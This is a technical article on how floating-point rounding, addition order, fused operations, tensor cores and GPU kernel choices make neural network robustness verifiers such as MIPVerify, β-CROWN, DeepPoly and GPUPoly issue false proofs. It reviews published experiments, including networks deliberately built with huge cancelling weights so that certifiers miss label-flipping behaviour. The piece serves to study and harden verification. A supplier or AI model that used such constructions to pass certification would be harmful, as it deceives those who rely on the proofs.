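A C compiler normally keeps additions in the order the programmer wrote them. *When SIMD Fails* (2025) shows that the GCC compiler will spread a floating-point sum over SIMD registers if the programmer allows it to treat addition as associative. Xie and colleagues compiled a simple summation loop with several compiler versions and settings and saw no change in the order, so a compiler does not always reorder additions when it is allowed to.

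Compilers made for neural networks can also change the order of additions. Louloudakis (2025), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks Across Different Computational Configurations*, names two common optimisations, operator fusion and constant folding. Fusion merges neighbouring operations into one kernel. If it merges a matrix product with the addition of the bias, for instance, the kernel may start its running total at the bias, computing ((b + r) + s) + t where the original network computed ((r + s) + t) + b. Constant folding calculates in advance whatever does not depend on the input. Autotuners add more variation because they try many block sizes on the machine at hand and keep the fastest. According to *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026), many techniques for speeding up large models work by changing the execution order, the precision or the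 implementation of an operation.

### Changes that are more than reordering

If a machine only regroups the additions, an interval that holds for every summation tree contains its result. Some optimisations also change the rounding or the numbers being added, and these changes must be analysed separately.

A fused multiply-add computes ab + c with one rounding instead of two. In arithmetic with three significant decimal digits, the two methods give different results for 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. A machine that rounds it first gets 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. A fused multiply-add subtracts 1.02 from the exact product and returns 0.0001.

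A verifier that rounds the product and the difference separately gets [1.02, 1.03] and then [0, 0.01], which contains both results. A verifier that uses the fused operation gets [0.0001, 0.0001], which misses the 0 of a machine without fusion. The asymmetry is general. Since ab lies between down(ab) and up(ab), and rounding preserves order,

down(down(ab) + c) ≤ fl(ab + c) ≤ up(up(ab) + c).

If it is unknown whether the deployed network fuses each multiplication with the addition that follows, a verifier can safely round after both operations, provided that it adds the terms in the same order as the network.

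Even when a compiler is known to fuse operations, the result can depend on which product it fuses. In 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.01 × 1.01, the machine can fuse only one of the two products with the subtraction and must round the other. Keeping the first product exact gives 1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001, and keeping the second exact gives −0.0001. Without fusion the result is 0. Rounding each operation outward separately gives the interval [−0.01, 0.01], which contains all three results.

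Tensor cores, the matrix units in Nvidia's GPUs, affect both how the additions are grouped and how precise they are. Xie and colleagues found that, for half-precision inputs, tensor cores add 5 numbers at a time on a V100, 9 on an A100 and 17 on an H100. The hardware computes the products exactly, aligns them with the largest number in the group, and cuts off the digits that do not fit, keeping at least 24 binary digits. The order within a group therefore makes no difference, but absorption still happens. Suppose a group consists of 2^24 and four ones, and the hardware keeps 24 digits. The last digit it keeps is worth 2, so it drops each 1 before adding and returns 2^24. A float32 verifier that adds the ones first gets an interval containing only 2^24 + 4. The hardware's result would have fallen inside the interval if it had been the exact sum rounded once.

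More precision does not necessarily make platforms agree. When Schlögl and colleagues converted one of their networks to other formats, 14 CPU platforms produced nine different outputs in float32, four in float64 and three in float16. Float16 can produce fewer distinct outputs without being more accurate, because its coarse rounding can give two slightly different numbers the same value.

Folding batch normalisation into a layer changes the layer's weights. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales a layer's outputs, and the scale is constant once training has ended, so a compiler can multiply it into the weights. In three-digit decimals, suppose the input is 3, the weight is 1.34 and the scale is 1.4. The original network computes 3 × 1.34 = 4.02 and then 4.02 × 1.4 = 5.628, which rounds to 5.63. The folded network has the weight 1.34 × 1.4 = 1.876, rounded to 1.88, and returns 5.64. A verifier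 that follows the original network computes the interval [5.62, 5.63], which misses the folded network's result even though the example contains no additions.

Convolution, the operation in which an image network slides a small filter over its input, allows even larger changes. Winograd convolution saves multiplications by first adding up inputs and filter weights. Suppose a filter with weights g₀, g₁ and g₂ moves along four inputs d₀ to d₃. The first output should be d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂. The Winograd method computes it as

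(d₀ − d₂)g₀ + (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2 + (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2.

In exact arithmetic the two formulas are equal, and the Winograd formula saves work because its last two products are reused for the next output. But it adds and subtracts d₂g₀, which is not in the original sum. With three decimal digits, let d₀ = 1, d₁ = 0, d₂ = 2000, g₀ = 1 and g₁ = g₂ = 0. The original sum is 1 + 0 + 0, which is 1 in every order. In the Winograd formula, 1 − 2000 rounds to −2000 and the other two terms are 1000 each, so the result is 0, which would fall outside even an interval that covered every tree of the original sum.

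Another method uses the Fourier transform, which turns convolution into elementwise multiplication but introduces rounding errors in both the forward and inverse transforms. GPU software often chooses between these methods by timing each one once, just before the first run, so the choice can depend on what else the computer is doing at that moment. In 33 sessions with the same network and input on an Nvidia P100, Schlögl and colleagues observed six different sequences of methods and four different outputs. Across all their GPU tests, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs. They traced this variation to the choice of method, so a verifier would need to know which method the software had picked for each layer in that session.

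Later layers may reduce a difference as well as pass it on. In the same experiments, ReLU tended to shrink deviations, and one convolution made two groups of platforms agree again, but a batch normalisation layer split one group in two.

### Measurements in language models

Language models make small deviations visible because they choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice affects the next. Thinking Machines Lab sent the model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most probable token. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 had "New York City". With kernels that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000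 answers were identical, which is strong evidence that batch size was the cause.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also varied the hardware, comparing 12 combinations of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises the results for bfloat16, which has only 8 significant bits. Accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, varied by up to 9% between settings, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens. For models that reason at length before answering, the outputs diverged within about 100 tokens on nearly every problem. In float32, the effect on the text largely disappeared.

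A model's text can stay the same when its token probabilities change, because a token's probability can change without another token overtaking it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore measures the probabilities, using different batch sizes and four GPU models from two manufacturers. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same model and prompt give different logits, the scores used to calculate these probabilities, on different combinations of software and hardware. The differences usually have no noticeable effect on the answer, but the paper uses them to identify the system that produced it.

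## What happened when verifiers and networks were tested?

Two groups used rounding errors to produce false robustness proofs before anyone tested verifiers on the order of additions. Both groups did this with MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. MIPVerify turns a robustness question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver, which computes in floating point and gives no firm guarantee about its rounding errors.

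### Two false proofs without any reordering

Jia and Rinard trained two small image classifiers to resist alterations, one for MNIST digits and one for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They then searched for images on which rounding could change the label. To find them, they dimmed a test image until it reached the limit of what the verifier MIPVerify could prove. MIPVerify reported the image robust at one brightness, but not at a brightness lower by less than one part in ten million. At that limit, some permitted alteration brings the margin between the two highest scores almost to zero, where rounding can decide which score is higher. Jia and Rinard took this alteration from the verifier and made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to its pixels until the float32 network gave a different label.

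They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five PyTorch implementations of convolution, a total of 320 cases, and refuted the verifier's proof in 82 of them. In 18 cases the altered image had the wrong label before any random changes. Winograd convolution, which has larger rounding errors than the other methods, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Each refutation concerns a single implementation and doesn't require it to change its order of additions. The solver used float64 and the network used float32, so their results would have differed slightly even if both had added the terms in the same order. The order matters only because it affects each implementation's rounding errors, and therefore which images yield a refutation.

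In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used ordinary images and designed the network instead. They extended an MNIST classifier so that it changes every label when the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, but an alteration of up to 0.1 can always brighten it enough, so every image is vulnerable. MIPVerify nevertheless reported that only 4.38% of the test images were vulnerable, the same figure as for the original classifier.

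The change of label depends on a neuron that computes ω − ω + 1. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solver uses a different order, loses the 1 to absorption and gets 0, so the verifier's model of the network never changes a label. Zombori and colleagues write that the attack "crucially depends on the order" in which a neuron adds its inputs and its bias. The network's own order was fixed and its result was exact, so the error was in the solver, and this is a failure of theoretical soundness. An interval with outward rounding would have contained the 1, whatever order the verifier used.

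Other verifiers also made errors on the same network in brief trials. The verifier nnenum wrongly reported 180 of 980 images as safe, and RefinePoly wrongly reported 33 of 980. Attack programs, which run the network itself, did better than the proofs. One found the changed labels for more than 30% of the images, and another found them for more than 90%.

Zombori and colleagues also found that adding random noise of about one part in a billion to every weight is a simple defence. The two huge weights then no longer cancel exactly, and their difference is far larger than 1, so absorbing the 1 can't change the neuron's sign. In about half of the noisy copies, the neuron stops working. In a copy where the neuron still worked, MIPVerify found the vulnerability for 98.3% of the images, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy stayed at 98.11%. Because the noise works by disrupting an exact cancellation,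 it doesn't help with images at the edge of provable robustness, like those of Jia and Rinard.

### A network whose answers depend on one sum

Szász and colleagues made a network's labels depend on the order of additions used in deployment. They started from the same MNIST classifier, which is trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and added a neuron with constant inputs, so it computes the same sum for every image. Depending on the order of additions, the result either leaves the labels alone or shifts each one to the next digit. The shift cuts accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%, so you can tell from the accuracy which result the machine computed. Accuracy doesn't fall to zero because the shift corrects a few images that the original classifier gets wrong.

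They built one pair of networks that react to the number format and three that react to the order:

| Test | Terms as written | Exact sum | Computed left to right | Labels shift if the result is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω, 1, −ω | 1 | 0 in the format of ω, 1 in a finer one | 0 in one version, 1 in the other |
| Order 1 | ω/4 four times, 1, −ω/4 four times, all repeated 15 times | 15 | 0 | anything but 0 |
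| Order 2 | 1/256 taken 512 times, ω, −ω | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Order 3 | 1 taken 512 times, ω, −ω | 512 | 512 | 0 |

The three order tests get progressively harder for a verifier because fewer of the addition orders it might use give an interval that contains the troublesome result.

Plain interval arithmetic succeeds in Order 1 if it follows the written order. In each of the 15 blocks, adding the 1 to ω leaves the lower end unchanged and raises the upper end by 2. The final interval is [0, 30], which contains both the computed 0 and the exact 15.

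In Order 2, the written order involves no rounding, so the interval is [2, 2], which excludes 0. Moving ω to any other position is enough to reveal the problem. If even one small term comes after ω, the terms before ω add up to less than 2, so rounding down takes the lower end back to ω, and subtracting ω leaves a lower bound of 0.

Order 3 is the earlier sum of 514 terms with the ones written first. Its lower bound reaches 0 only if ω comes first or second. In every other position, at least two ones come before ω and raise the total to at least ω + 2, so rounding down cannot bring it back to ω. A verifier that picks an order without regard to this sum will almost certainly exclude 0.

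### The same network on one computer

Szász and colleagues ran these networks on a single computer with an eight-core AMD processor and an Nvidia RTX 4080 SUPER. They used two neural network libraries, PyTorch and Flux (written for the Julia language), and gave the network either one image or ten at a time. The precision networks behaved as designed, with an accuracy of 0.11% in the targeted format and 98.11% in the other. The order networks gave these accuracies:

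| Test | Batch size | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Order 1 | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Order 2 | 1 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Order 2 | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Order 3 | 1 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Order 3 | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |

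Order 1 shifted the labels in five of the eight environments. For three of the four combinations of library and processor, going from one image at a time to ten changed whether the labels shifted, with the same weights on the same machine. Order 2 shifted the labels only in Flux on the GPU with one image at a time.

Order 3 never shifted them. Its result must be exactly 0, which requires ω to absorb all 512 ones. Libraries that keep several running totals lose only some of the ones, which probably explains why none of these environments returned 0. An accuracy of 98.11% does not show that a machine added the terms from left to right, since many other orders also leave the labels unchanged.

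### Ten verifier configurations

Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers on the networks. MIPVerify starts with outward-rounded interval arithmetic and uses its solver for what remains. β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and MN-BaB split a hard problem into smaller ones and bound each neuron with linear functions. DeepPoly and DeepZ are faster, incomplete verifiers that add margins for rounding. RefinePoly and RefineZono use a solver for the cases that DeepPoly and DeepZ leave undecided. The team ran β-CROWN in three settings, for a total of ten configurations.

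Each configuration checked whether the classifications of the first 100 MNIST test images were robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. On the original classifier, the complete verifiers proved 97 images robust, DeepPoly 96 and DeepZ 94. On the altered networks, they should prove none robust if a proof has to hold wherever the network may run. In the table, "caught" means the verifier proved none of the images robust, and "missed" means it reported false proofs.

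| Verifier | Runs in | Precision | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Network of Zombori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | float64, CPU | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | float64, GPU | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN | float32, CPU | missed | caught | missed | missed | not tested |
| β-CROWN | float64, CPU | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
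| β-CROWN | float64, GPU | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| GCP-CROWN | float64, CPU | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| DeepPoly | float64, CPU | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| RefinePoly | float64, CPU | missed | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepZ | float64, CPU | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| RefineZono | float64, CPU | missed | caught | caught | missed | solver error |

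All ten verifiers missed the precision test and Order 3. On these, they generally reported the same number of robust images as for the original classifier, as if the extra neuron were not there. The network from 2021 exposed a different weakness, as the last column shows. DeepPoly and DeepZ detected it on their own, while RefinePoly, which adds a solver to DeepPoly, missed it.

Order 2 provides the most direct evidence against the verifiers because the errors occurred on a real machine. MIPVerify reported 97 of 100 images as robust, but the same network mislabelled nearly every image when run in Flux on the GPU, one image at a time. Five other configurations failed in the same way.

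With Order 3, by contrast, the network kept its normal labels in all eight environments, so no tested deployment contradicted the verifiers. Their proofs are false only if a proof must hold for every possible order. Szász and colleagues argue that proofs should meet this standard because it is very hard to list the orders that can occur in a complex environment. That reason is sound when the deployment is unknown. The ten failures on Order 3 are evidence of what the verifiers fail to rule out, but they don't indicate how often such a result occurs.

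Not every failure was due to the order of additions. According to Szász and colleagues, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN ignore rounding even in their own calculations, and MN-BaB only adds a small constant in certain places, so these three programs might also have failed on a network with a single fixed order. MIPVerify's interval step, DeepPoly and DeepZ do account for rounding, so their failure on Order 3 shows more clearly that a correct interval for the exact sum can exclude a sum computed in another order.

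In the precision test, most of the verifiers ran in float64 on a network that shifts its labels in float32. As in the earlier example where the verifier used a finer format than the network, their interval is exact, [1, 1], and misses the computed 0. The float32 version of β-CROWN ran on the opposite network, which shifts its labels in float64. An outward-rounded float32 interval would have been [0, 2], which contains both results, so this failure came from the missing outward rounding and not from the choice of format.

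Some of the passes also mean less than they seem to. MIPVerify and MN-BaB detected Order 1 because the network already shifted its labels in the environment where the verifiers ran, so the unaltered images were misclassified and there was nothing left to prove. On another computer, the same programs might have missed it. DeepPoly, DeepZ and their refinements detected Order 2 because their intervals are wider, which Szász and colleagues call a lucky accident.

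These networks are easy to recognise because they contain weights as large as ω or a sizeable fraction of it. Szász and colleagues write that their aim was theoretical and that anyone looking would notice. An accuracy test would also expose the networks if it ran in the exact deployment environment. A tester who ran the Order 2 network in Flux on the GPU with ten images at a time would measure 98.11% accuracy, but a service that handled one image at a time on the same machine would get 0.11%.

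### Networks that nobody tampered with

Murray looked for false certificates on normally trained networks, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that makes no rounding errors itself because it works with exact fractions. The certifier also has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It calculates a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes, and certifies an image if the margin exceeds L times the permitted distance. Because L usually overestimates the change, most certified images have a larger margin than they need, and the excess might have been enough to offset the network's rounding errors.

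Murray collected 30 counterexamples for each of three float32 classifiers, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST respectively. Each counterexample consists of a certified input and another input within the certified distance that the network labels differently. The distances ranged from about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6, far smaller than the 0.141 to 0.3 at which people normally evaluate these classifiers.

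The radii follow the number format closely:

| Format of the network | Radii of the counterexamples | As a multiple of u |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 | about 1 to 18 |
| float32 | 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 | about 1 to 34 |
| float64 | 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 | about 1 to 45 |

Stored images cannot be that close together in float32. Each pixel takes one of 256 values between 0 and 1, so two different images are at least 1/255 (about 0.004) apart. Murray therefore ran a second search at the usual distances, starting from ordinary test images and allowing only pixel values that a stored image can have. It found no counterexamples for the three normally trained classifiers. Such a search can miss counterexamples, so this isn't a proof, but there is a plausible explanation. To refute a certificate, the rounding errors must exceed both the margin by which the image passed and the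 amount by which L overestimates the change, and in these networks they were far too small.

Murray then changed the biases of the same classifiers, adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic. The constant for the MNIST classifier was one million. Float32 numbers just below a million are 0.0625 apart, so the additions in the last layer produce large rounding errors, which remain after the constant is subtracted. The gap between the computed output and the exact one grew by about six orders of magnitude, but accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. L does not depend on the biases, so the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images.

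This time the search among stored images found counterexamples to 24 certificates for MNIST, 204 for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

All of these results come from one fixed order of additions. Murray ran the networks in a single thread and rounded after every operation, so the counterexamples show how far one particular execution differs from exact arithmetic. The certificates they refute are also based on Lipschitz constants, not intervals. The counterexamples are indirectly relevant to summation order because huge intermediate totals that later cancel also make two orders disagree by a large amount, as in the matrix product where the batch size changed a result by more than 1,600.

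### Changing the order and nothing else

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, kept the weights and input fixed and varied only the order of additions. Their simplest classifier adds 1,000 products and assigns one class if the total is at least zero and another if it is negative. They chose inputs for which the exact total is zero, so any rounding error could decide the class.

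In 1,000 identical runs with atomic addition on an Nvidia H100 GPU, the totals varied by about 0.9 × 10^-9 in either direction. Simulated changes of order gave a range of about 3 × 10^-9. The researchers then moved the input away from the boundary between the classes in steps of 10^-12. The class stopped changing after 700 steps in the real runs and after 2,400 in the simulation. The class therefore changed in the real runs over less than a third of the distance within which some order of addition could change it.

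Other work on the same GPU can change which answer the classifier gives. When a matrix multiplication of a suitable size ran at the same time, the classifier gave a chosen answer at least 82.7% of the time for inputs close enough to the boundary. The effect was gone at 2,400 steps. Shanmugavelu and colleagues point out that this could happen by accident on a shared cloud GPU.

They also tested graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network of linked items and usually run on software that relies on atomic addition. They trained 100 copies of one model on the CORA citation graph and used each to classify 500 papers. With a fixed order of additions, the copies classified an average of 405 papers correctly. The average was still 405 with atomic addition and 10,000 repeated runs, even when a paper counted as wrong if any run misclassified it. When an optimisation program searched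 for the most harmful orders, the average fell to 402.

The effect was larger after an attack on the inputs had pushed many papers towards a boundary. In one such test, the average fell from 316 with a fixed order to 303 with a second job on the GPU and to 298 with the most harmful orders found by optimisation. According to the paper's abstract, standard tests may overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%, but that figure doesn't follow from the paper's counts. The largest loss is 13 of 500 papers (2.6%) with the second job and 19 of 500 (3.8%) with the optimised orders. The optimisation also allowed any rearrangement, whereas a real GPU may never produce the worst ones.

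Reordering the additions alone can change classifications, without any tampering or change to the input. This happens for inputs extremely close to a decision boundary. On unaltered inputs, reordering made this model misclassify at most three more papers out of 500.

### Untrusted weights and comfortable margins

The experiments support two quite different assessments, and which one applies depends mainly on who supplies the weights.

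Zombori and colleagues consider an authority that certifies networks before anyone may use them. Jia and Rinard describe a company that runs a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from outside. In both cases the supplier chooses the weights and has a reason to want a false proof. Rounding errors are usually small, but the supplier can make them as large as necessary. Szász and colleagues cut a network's accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11% by changing the batch size. Jia and Rinard also misled CROWN, an incomplete verifier related to β-CROWN, with weights constructed for the purpose, and found refuting inputs for all five implementations of convolution. When the weights are untrusted, a proof about the real-valued network offers no protection against this kind of attack. Checking for enormous weights would catch the networks of Zombori and colleagues and of Szász and colleagues in their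 plain form. It would miss the network that misled CROWN, whose weights are ordinary random numbers, and Murray's altered classifiers, in which only the biases are enormous.

The same experiments are mostly reassuring for a float32 network trained in the normal way by its owner. Murray found no stored image that was a counterexample to the certificate of a test image. Jia and Rinard had to adjust the brightness of their images to within one part in ten million to reach the edge of provable robustness. CROWN proved 29 of their 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the 32 adjusted ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify images so close to the edge, where rounding could make a certificate false. A complete verifier lacks this protection because it is designed to prove every true robustness claim, including those right at the edge.

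Jia and Rinard reject the idea of proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only for changes of up to 0.09999, because the necessary allowance depends on the network and the proof doesn't indicate how large it should be. Murray's altered classifiers support this objection. They had the same Lipschitz constants as the originals and nearly the same margins and accuracy, but their rounding errors were about a million times larger. A certifier that uses real arithmetic cannot distinguish them from the originals. A small allowance is probably enough for an ordinary network, but establishing that requires a bound on that network's rounding errors.

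The reassurance also depends on the number format. In float16, Murray's counterexamples had radii of up to 0.009, more than the 0.004 distance between two stored images that differ by one step in one pixel. The unit roundoff of bfloat16 is eight times that of float16.

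## Do finer bounds or added rounding margins cover every order?

Most of the verifiers that failed these tests use more refined methods than plain interval arithmetic. Several calculate tighter bounds, and DeepPoly and DeepZ also widen their bounds to allow for rounding in the deployed network. Tighter bounds do not help with the order of additions. The usual widening covers rounding in one given order, although the developers of the verifier GPUPoly claim that their widening covers every order.

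### Bounds that keep track of the inputs

IBP loses precision because it does not track when two neurons depend on the same inputs, which is why it proved nothing in the earlier two-neuron example with a bias of 0.5.

DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced, avoids much of this loss. For each neuron it stores an interval and two linear formulas in earlier neurons, one that is never above the neuron's value and one that is never below it. For a weighted sum, both formulas are simply the sum. A ReLU whose input x never changes sign is also easy, because its output is always x or always 0. If x lies in [l, u] with l negative and u positive, DeepPoly takes the straight line between the ReLU's values at the two ends as the upper formula:

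ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The lower formula is either 0 or x, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines.

In the two-neuron example, the input x₁ − x₂ of the second neuron lies in [−0.25, 0.75], so its output is at most 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1875. The first neuron is always positive and equals 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. The margin is therefore at least

2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1875 = 1.25x₁ − 0.25x₂ + 0.3125.

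With x₁ in [0.25, 0.75] and x₂ in [0, 0.5], the smallest value of this formula is 0.5, which is the true minimum. The bound is tight because parts of x₁ and x₂ cancel before the verifier substitutes the intervals.

In a deeper network, DeepPoly uses backsubstitution, replacing each neuron in a formula with that neuron's own formula, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. In Singh and colleagues' example with two hidden layers, subtracting the intervals of the two outputs gives [−1, 5.5] for the margin, while backsubstitution gives [1, 4], which proves robustness.

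CROWN uses linear bounds of the same kind. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) states that CROWN's full version is as precise as DeepPoly. DeepZ instead uses zonotopes, which represent each neuron as a midpoint plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the two-neuron example, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.25e₁ and x₂ = 0.25 + 0.25e₂. Subtracting x₁ from itself cancels the e₁ terms and gives exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic would give [−0.5, 0.5]. A ReLU whose input can change sign adds a new unknown to cover the gap between the ReLU and a straight line.

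The gain can be large for networks that were not trained to have tight interval bounds. On a normally trained network with six layers, GPUPoly, which runs DeepPoly's method on a graphics processor, proved 7,291 of 9,844 MNIST images robust. CROWN-IBP, a faster method that mixes interval and linear bounds, proved none. On one network trained with CROWN-IBP, GPUPoly and CROWN-IBP proved 9,338 and 9,332 images robust, respectively.

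### Constants leave nothing to cancel

None of this helps with a neuron whose inputs are constants. Its linear formulas contain no variables and its zonotope contains no unknowns, so the verifier can only add up the constants and round outward, as IBP does. If it adds the 512 ones first in the sum of 514 terms, it again gets [512, 512], which does not contain the computed 0. The counterexample to plain intervals therefore also applies to polyhedral and zonotope bounds.

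Tighter bounds can even miss an output that plain intervals contain. Suppose a network computes (x + ω) − ω for x in [1.25, 1.75]. A verifier that simplifies the formula to x gets the same interval, [1.25, 1.75]. The machine rounds x + ω to ω + 2 for every such x and returns 2, which is outside that interval. Plain interval arithmetic in the same order gives [ω, ω + 2] and then [0, 2], which contains the result.

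Here the network uses a single, known order of additions. The bound still fails because the simplification uses algebra that is valid only for real numbers. In GPUPoly, each step of backsubstitution multiplies a matrix of coefficients by a matrix of weights, and the deployed network doesn't perform the additions in that product. The earlier proof by induction therefore doesn't apply, because it requires the verifier and the network to use the same addition tree. This kind of verifier needs an explicit allowance for the network's rounding even when the order is fixed.

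### Widening for a given expression

The standard allowance for rounding comes from work on aircraft software. In *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* (2004), Miné wanted to prove that a 132,000-line C program never overflows or divides by zero. Plain interval analysis produced 922 possible errors to check by hand. More precise methods cut this to six, but they relied on the algebra of real numbers. Miné therefore replaced each floating-point expression with a linear formula over the real numbers whose coefficients are intervals wide enough to include the rounding errors.

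Let L(e) be the linear formula for an expression e, and let ⊕ and ⊗ stand for the machine's rounded addition and multiplication. The rules for adding two expressions and for multiplying one by a constant w are

L(e₁ ⊕ e₂) = L(e₁) + L(e₂) + ε(L(e₁)) + ε(L(e₂)) + m[−1, 1],

L(w ⊗ e) = wL(e) + wε(L(e)) + m[−1, 1].

Here ε(L) is the formula L with every coefficient [a, b] replaced by the larger of |a| and |b|, multiplied by [−2u, 2u]. The number m, the smallest positive number in the format, covers underflow, when a result is so close to zero that its relative error can exceed 2u.

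The rule for addition is valid because, apart from underflow, rounding changes p + q by at most 2u|p + q| in any rounding mode, and |p + q| is at most |p| + |q|. Using a separate error term for each of the two numbers keeps the formula linear. In Miné's own example, Y and Z are float32 numbers between 0 and 1, and the formula for Y ⊕ Z is

[1 − 2^-23, 1 + 2^-23](Y + Z) + m[−1, 1].

For (x + ω) − ω, the error terms are about 2 for the addition and about 4 for the subtraction, because both operands of the subtraction are about the size of ω. With x in [1.25, 1.75], these terms widen the interval to about [−4.75, 7.75], which contains the floating-point result, 2.

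Widening also removes the restriction on number formats. Miné's error terms depend only on the network's format, so the verifier can calculate in any format, even a finer one. For ω + 1 − ω in float32, where ω = 2^24, these terms give bounds of about [−5, 7], even if the verifier works in float64. The bounds contain both the exact result, 1, and the float32 result, 0. A float64 verifier with float32 error terms would therefore have correctly bounded the sum in the earlier precision test.

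Miné proves that the interval from the linear formula contains the rounded value of the expression, provided that each variable lies in its interval and the calculation doesn't overflow. The theorem covers every rounding mode but only one order of additions, because the parentheses are part of the expression. That was enough for Miné because the program under analysis specified the order of its operations.

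The paper notes beside several formulas that "any summation order" is sound. These formulas describe sums that the analyser computes after it has included the program's rounding errors. The analyser can add the resulting intervals in any order because outward rounding always keeps the exact sum inside. The remark does not cover changes to the order in which the program itself adds its numbers.

### GPUPoly's claim

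Singh and colleagues adopt Miné's interval coefficients for DeepPoly and call the result sound for floating-point arithmetic, without saying whether this includes changes in the order of additions. Müller and colleagues go further, writing that GPUPoly captures all results possible under different rounding modes and orders of execution, "thus handling associativity correctly". They cite the attacks of Jia and Rinard and of Zombori and colleagues as the reason this matters. Their claim is about the deployed network, since they mention errors that the lack of associativity causes during inference.

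GPUPoly rounds every interval operation outward and also moves the terms of every sum to the next floating-point number in the direction that widens the bound. Müller and colleagues refer to Miné for the details. The interval coefficients double GPUPoly's memory use and more than double its floating-point operations.

Szász and colleagues prove that Miné's widening is not practically sound when the order of additions can change.

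Murray examined the source code of the certifier GPUPoly. The code rounds each product to nearest, then widens it into an interval by one unit in the last place (the distance to the next floating-point number) in each direction. It adds these intervals with outward rounding but makes no further allowance for rounding in the network's own additions. A comment in the code gives the intended guarantee as "user evaluates with precision T, in any order for additions", where T is the number format.

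Murray explains that the additions need no extra allowance when the network adds in the same order as the analysis, for the reason given in the earlier proof by induction. For other orders, Murray accepts the claim of GPUPoly's developers without testing it.

### The claim applied to the 514 terms

GPUPoly was not among the eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested, but its rule is simple enough to apply by hand. Take the 512 ones, ω and −ω in float64, and suppose that the analysis adds the ones first. The rule turns the terms into these intervals:

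- 1 becomes [1 − u, 1 + 2u].
- ω becomes [ω − 1, ω + 2].
- −ω becomes [−ω − 2, −ω + 1].

The 512 ones add up to 512, with an error of less than a billionth on either side. Adding ω and rounding outward gives [ω + 510, ω + 516], whose ends are not symmetric about ω + 512 because the gap between floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two. Adding −ω then gives [508, 517]. A machine that starts with ω and rounds to nearest returns 0, far outside this interval, so by this calculation the claim that the bounds hold for any order is false.

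Miné's formula gives a similar result. Its error terms are negligible for the ones, about 2 for adding ω, and about 4 for subtracting it, so the interval is about [506, 518].

The next table repeats both calculations with other terms in place of the 512 ones. The intervals were calculated from the published rules, not by running the programs. The intervals for Miné's formula leave out the analyser's own rounding, which would add a few units on each side.

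| Terms added before ω and −ω | Exact sum | Machine that starts with ω | Miné's formula | GPUPoly's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, taken 2 times | 2 | 0 | about [−4, 8] | [−2, 7] |
| 1, taken 8 times | 8 | 0 | about [2, 14] | [4, 13] |
| 1, taken 512 times | 512 | 0 | about [506, 518] | [508, 517] |
| 1/256, taken 512 times | 2 | 0 | about [−4, 8] | [−2, 7] |

With two ones, both intervals contain the machine's result, so widening fixes the smallest counterexamples to plain interval arithmetic. But widening adds only a few units in each direction, however many ones there are, while each additional 1 increases the amount that absorption can remove, and with eight ones neither interval contains 0.

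The last row of the table is the sum from the Order 2 test, which DeepPoly and DeepZ passed. Widening the plain interval, [2, 2], by about 6 makes it include 0, which probably explains why they passed. This is also consistent with their failure on Order 3, where the same widening leaves the lower bound near 506.

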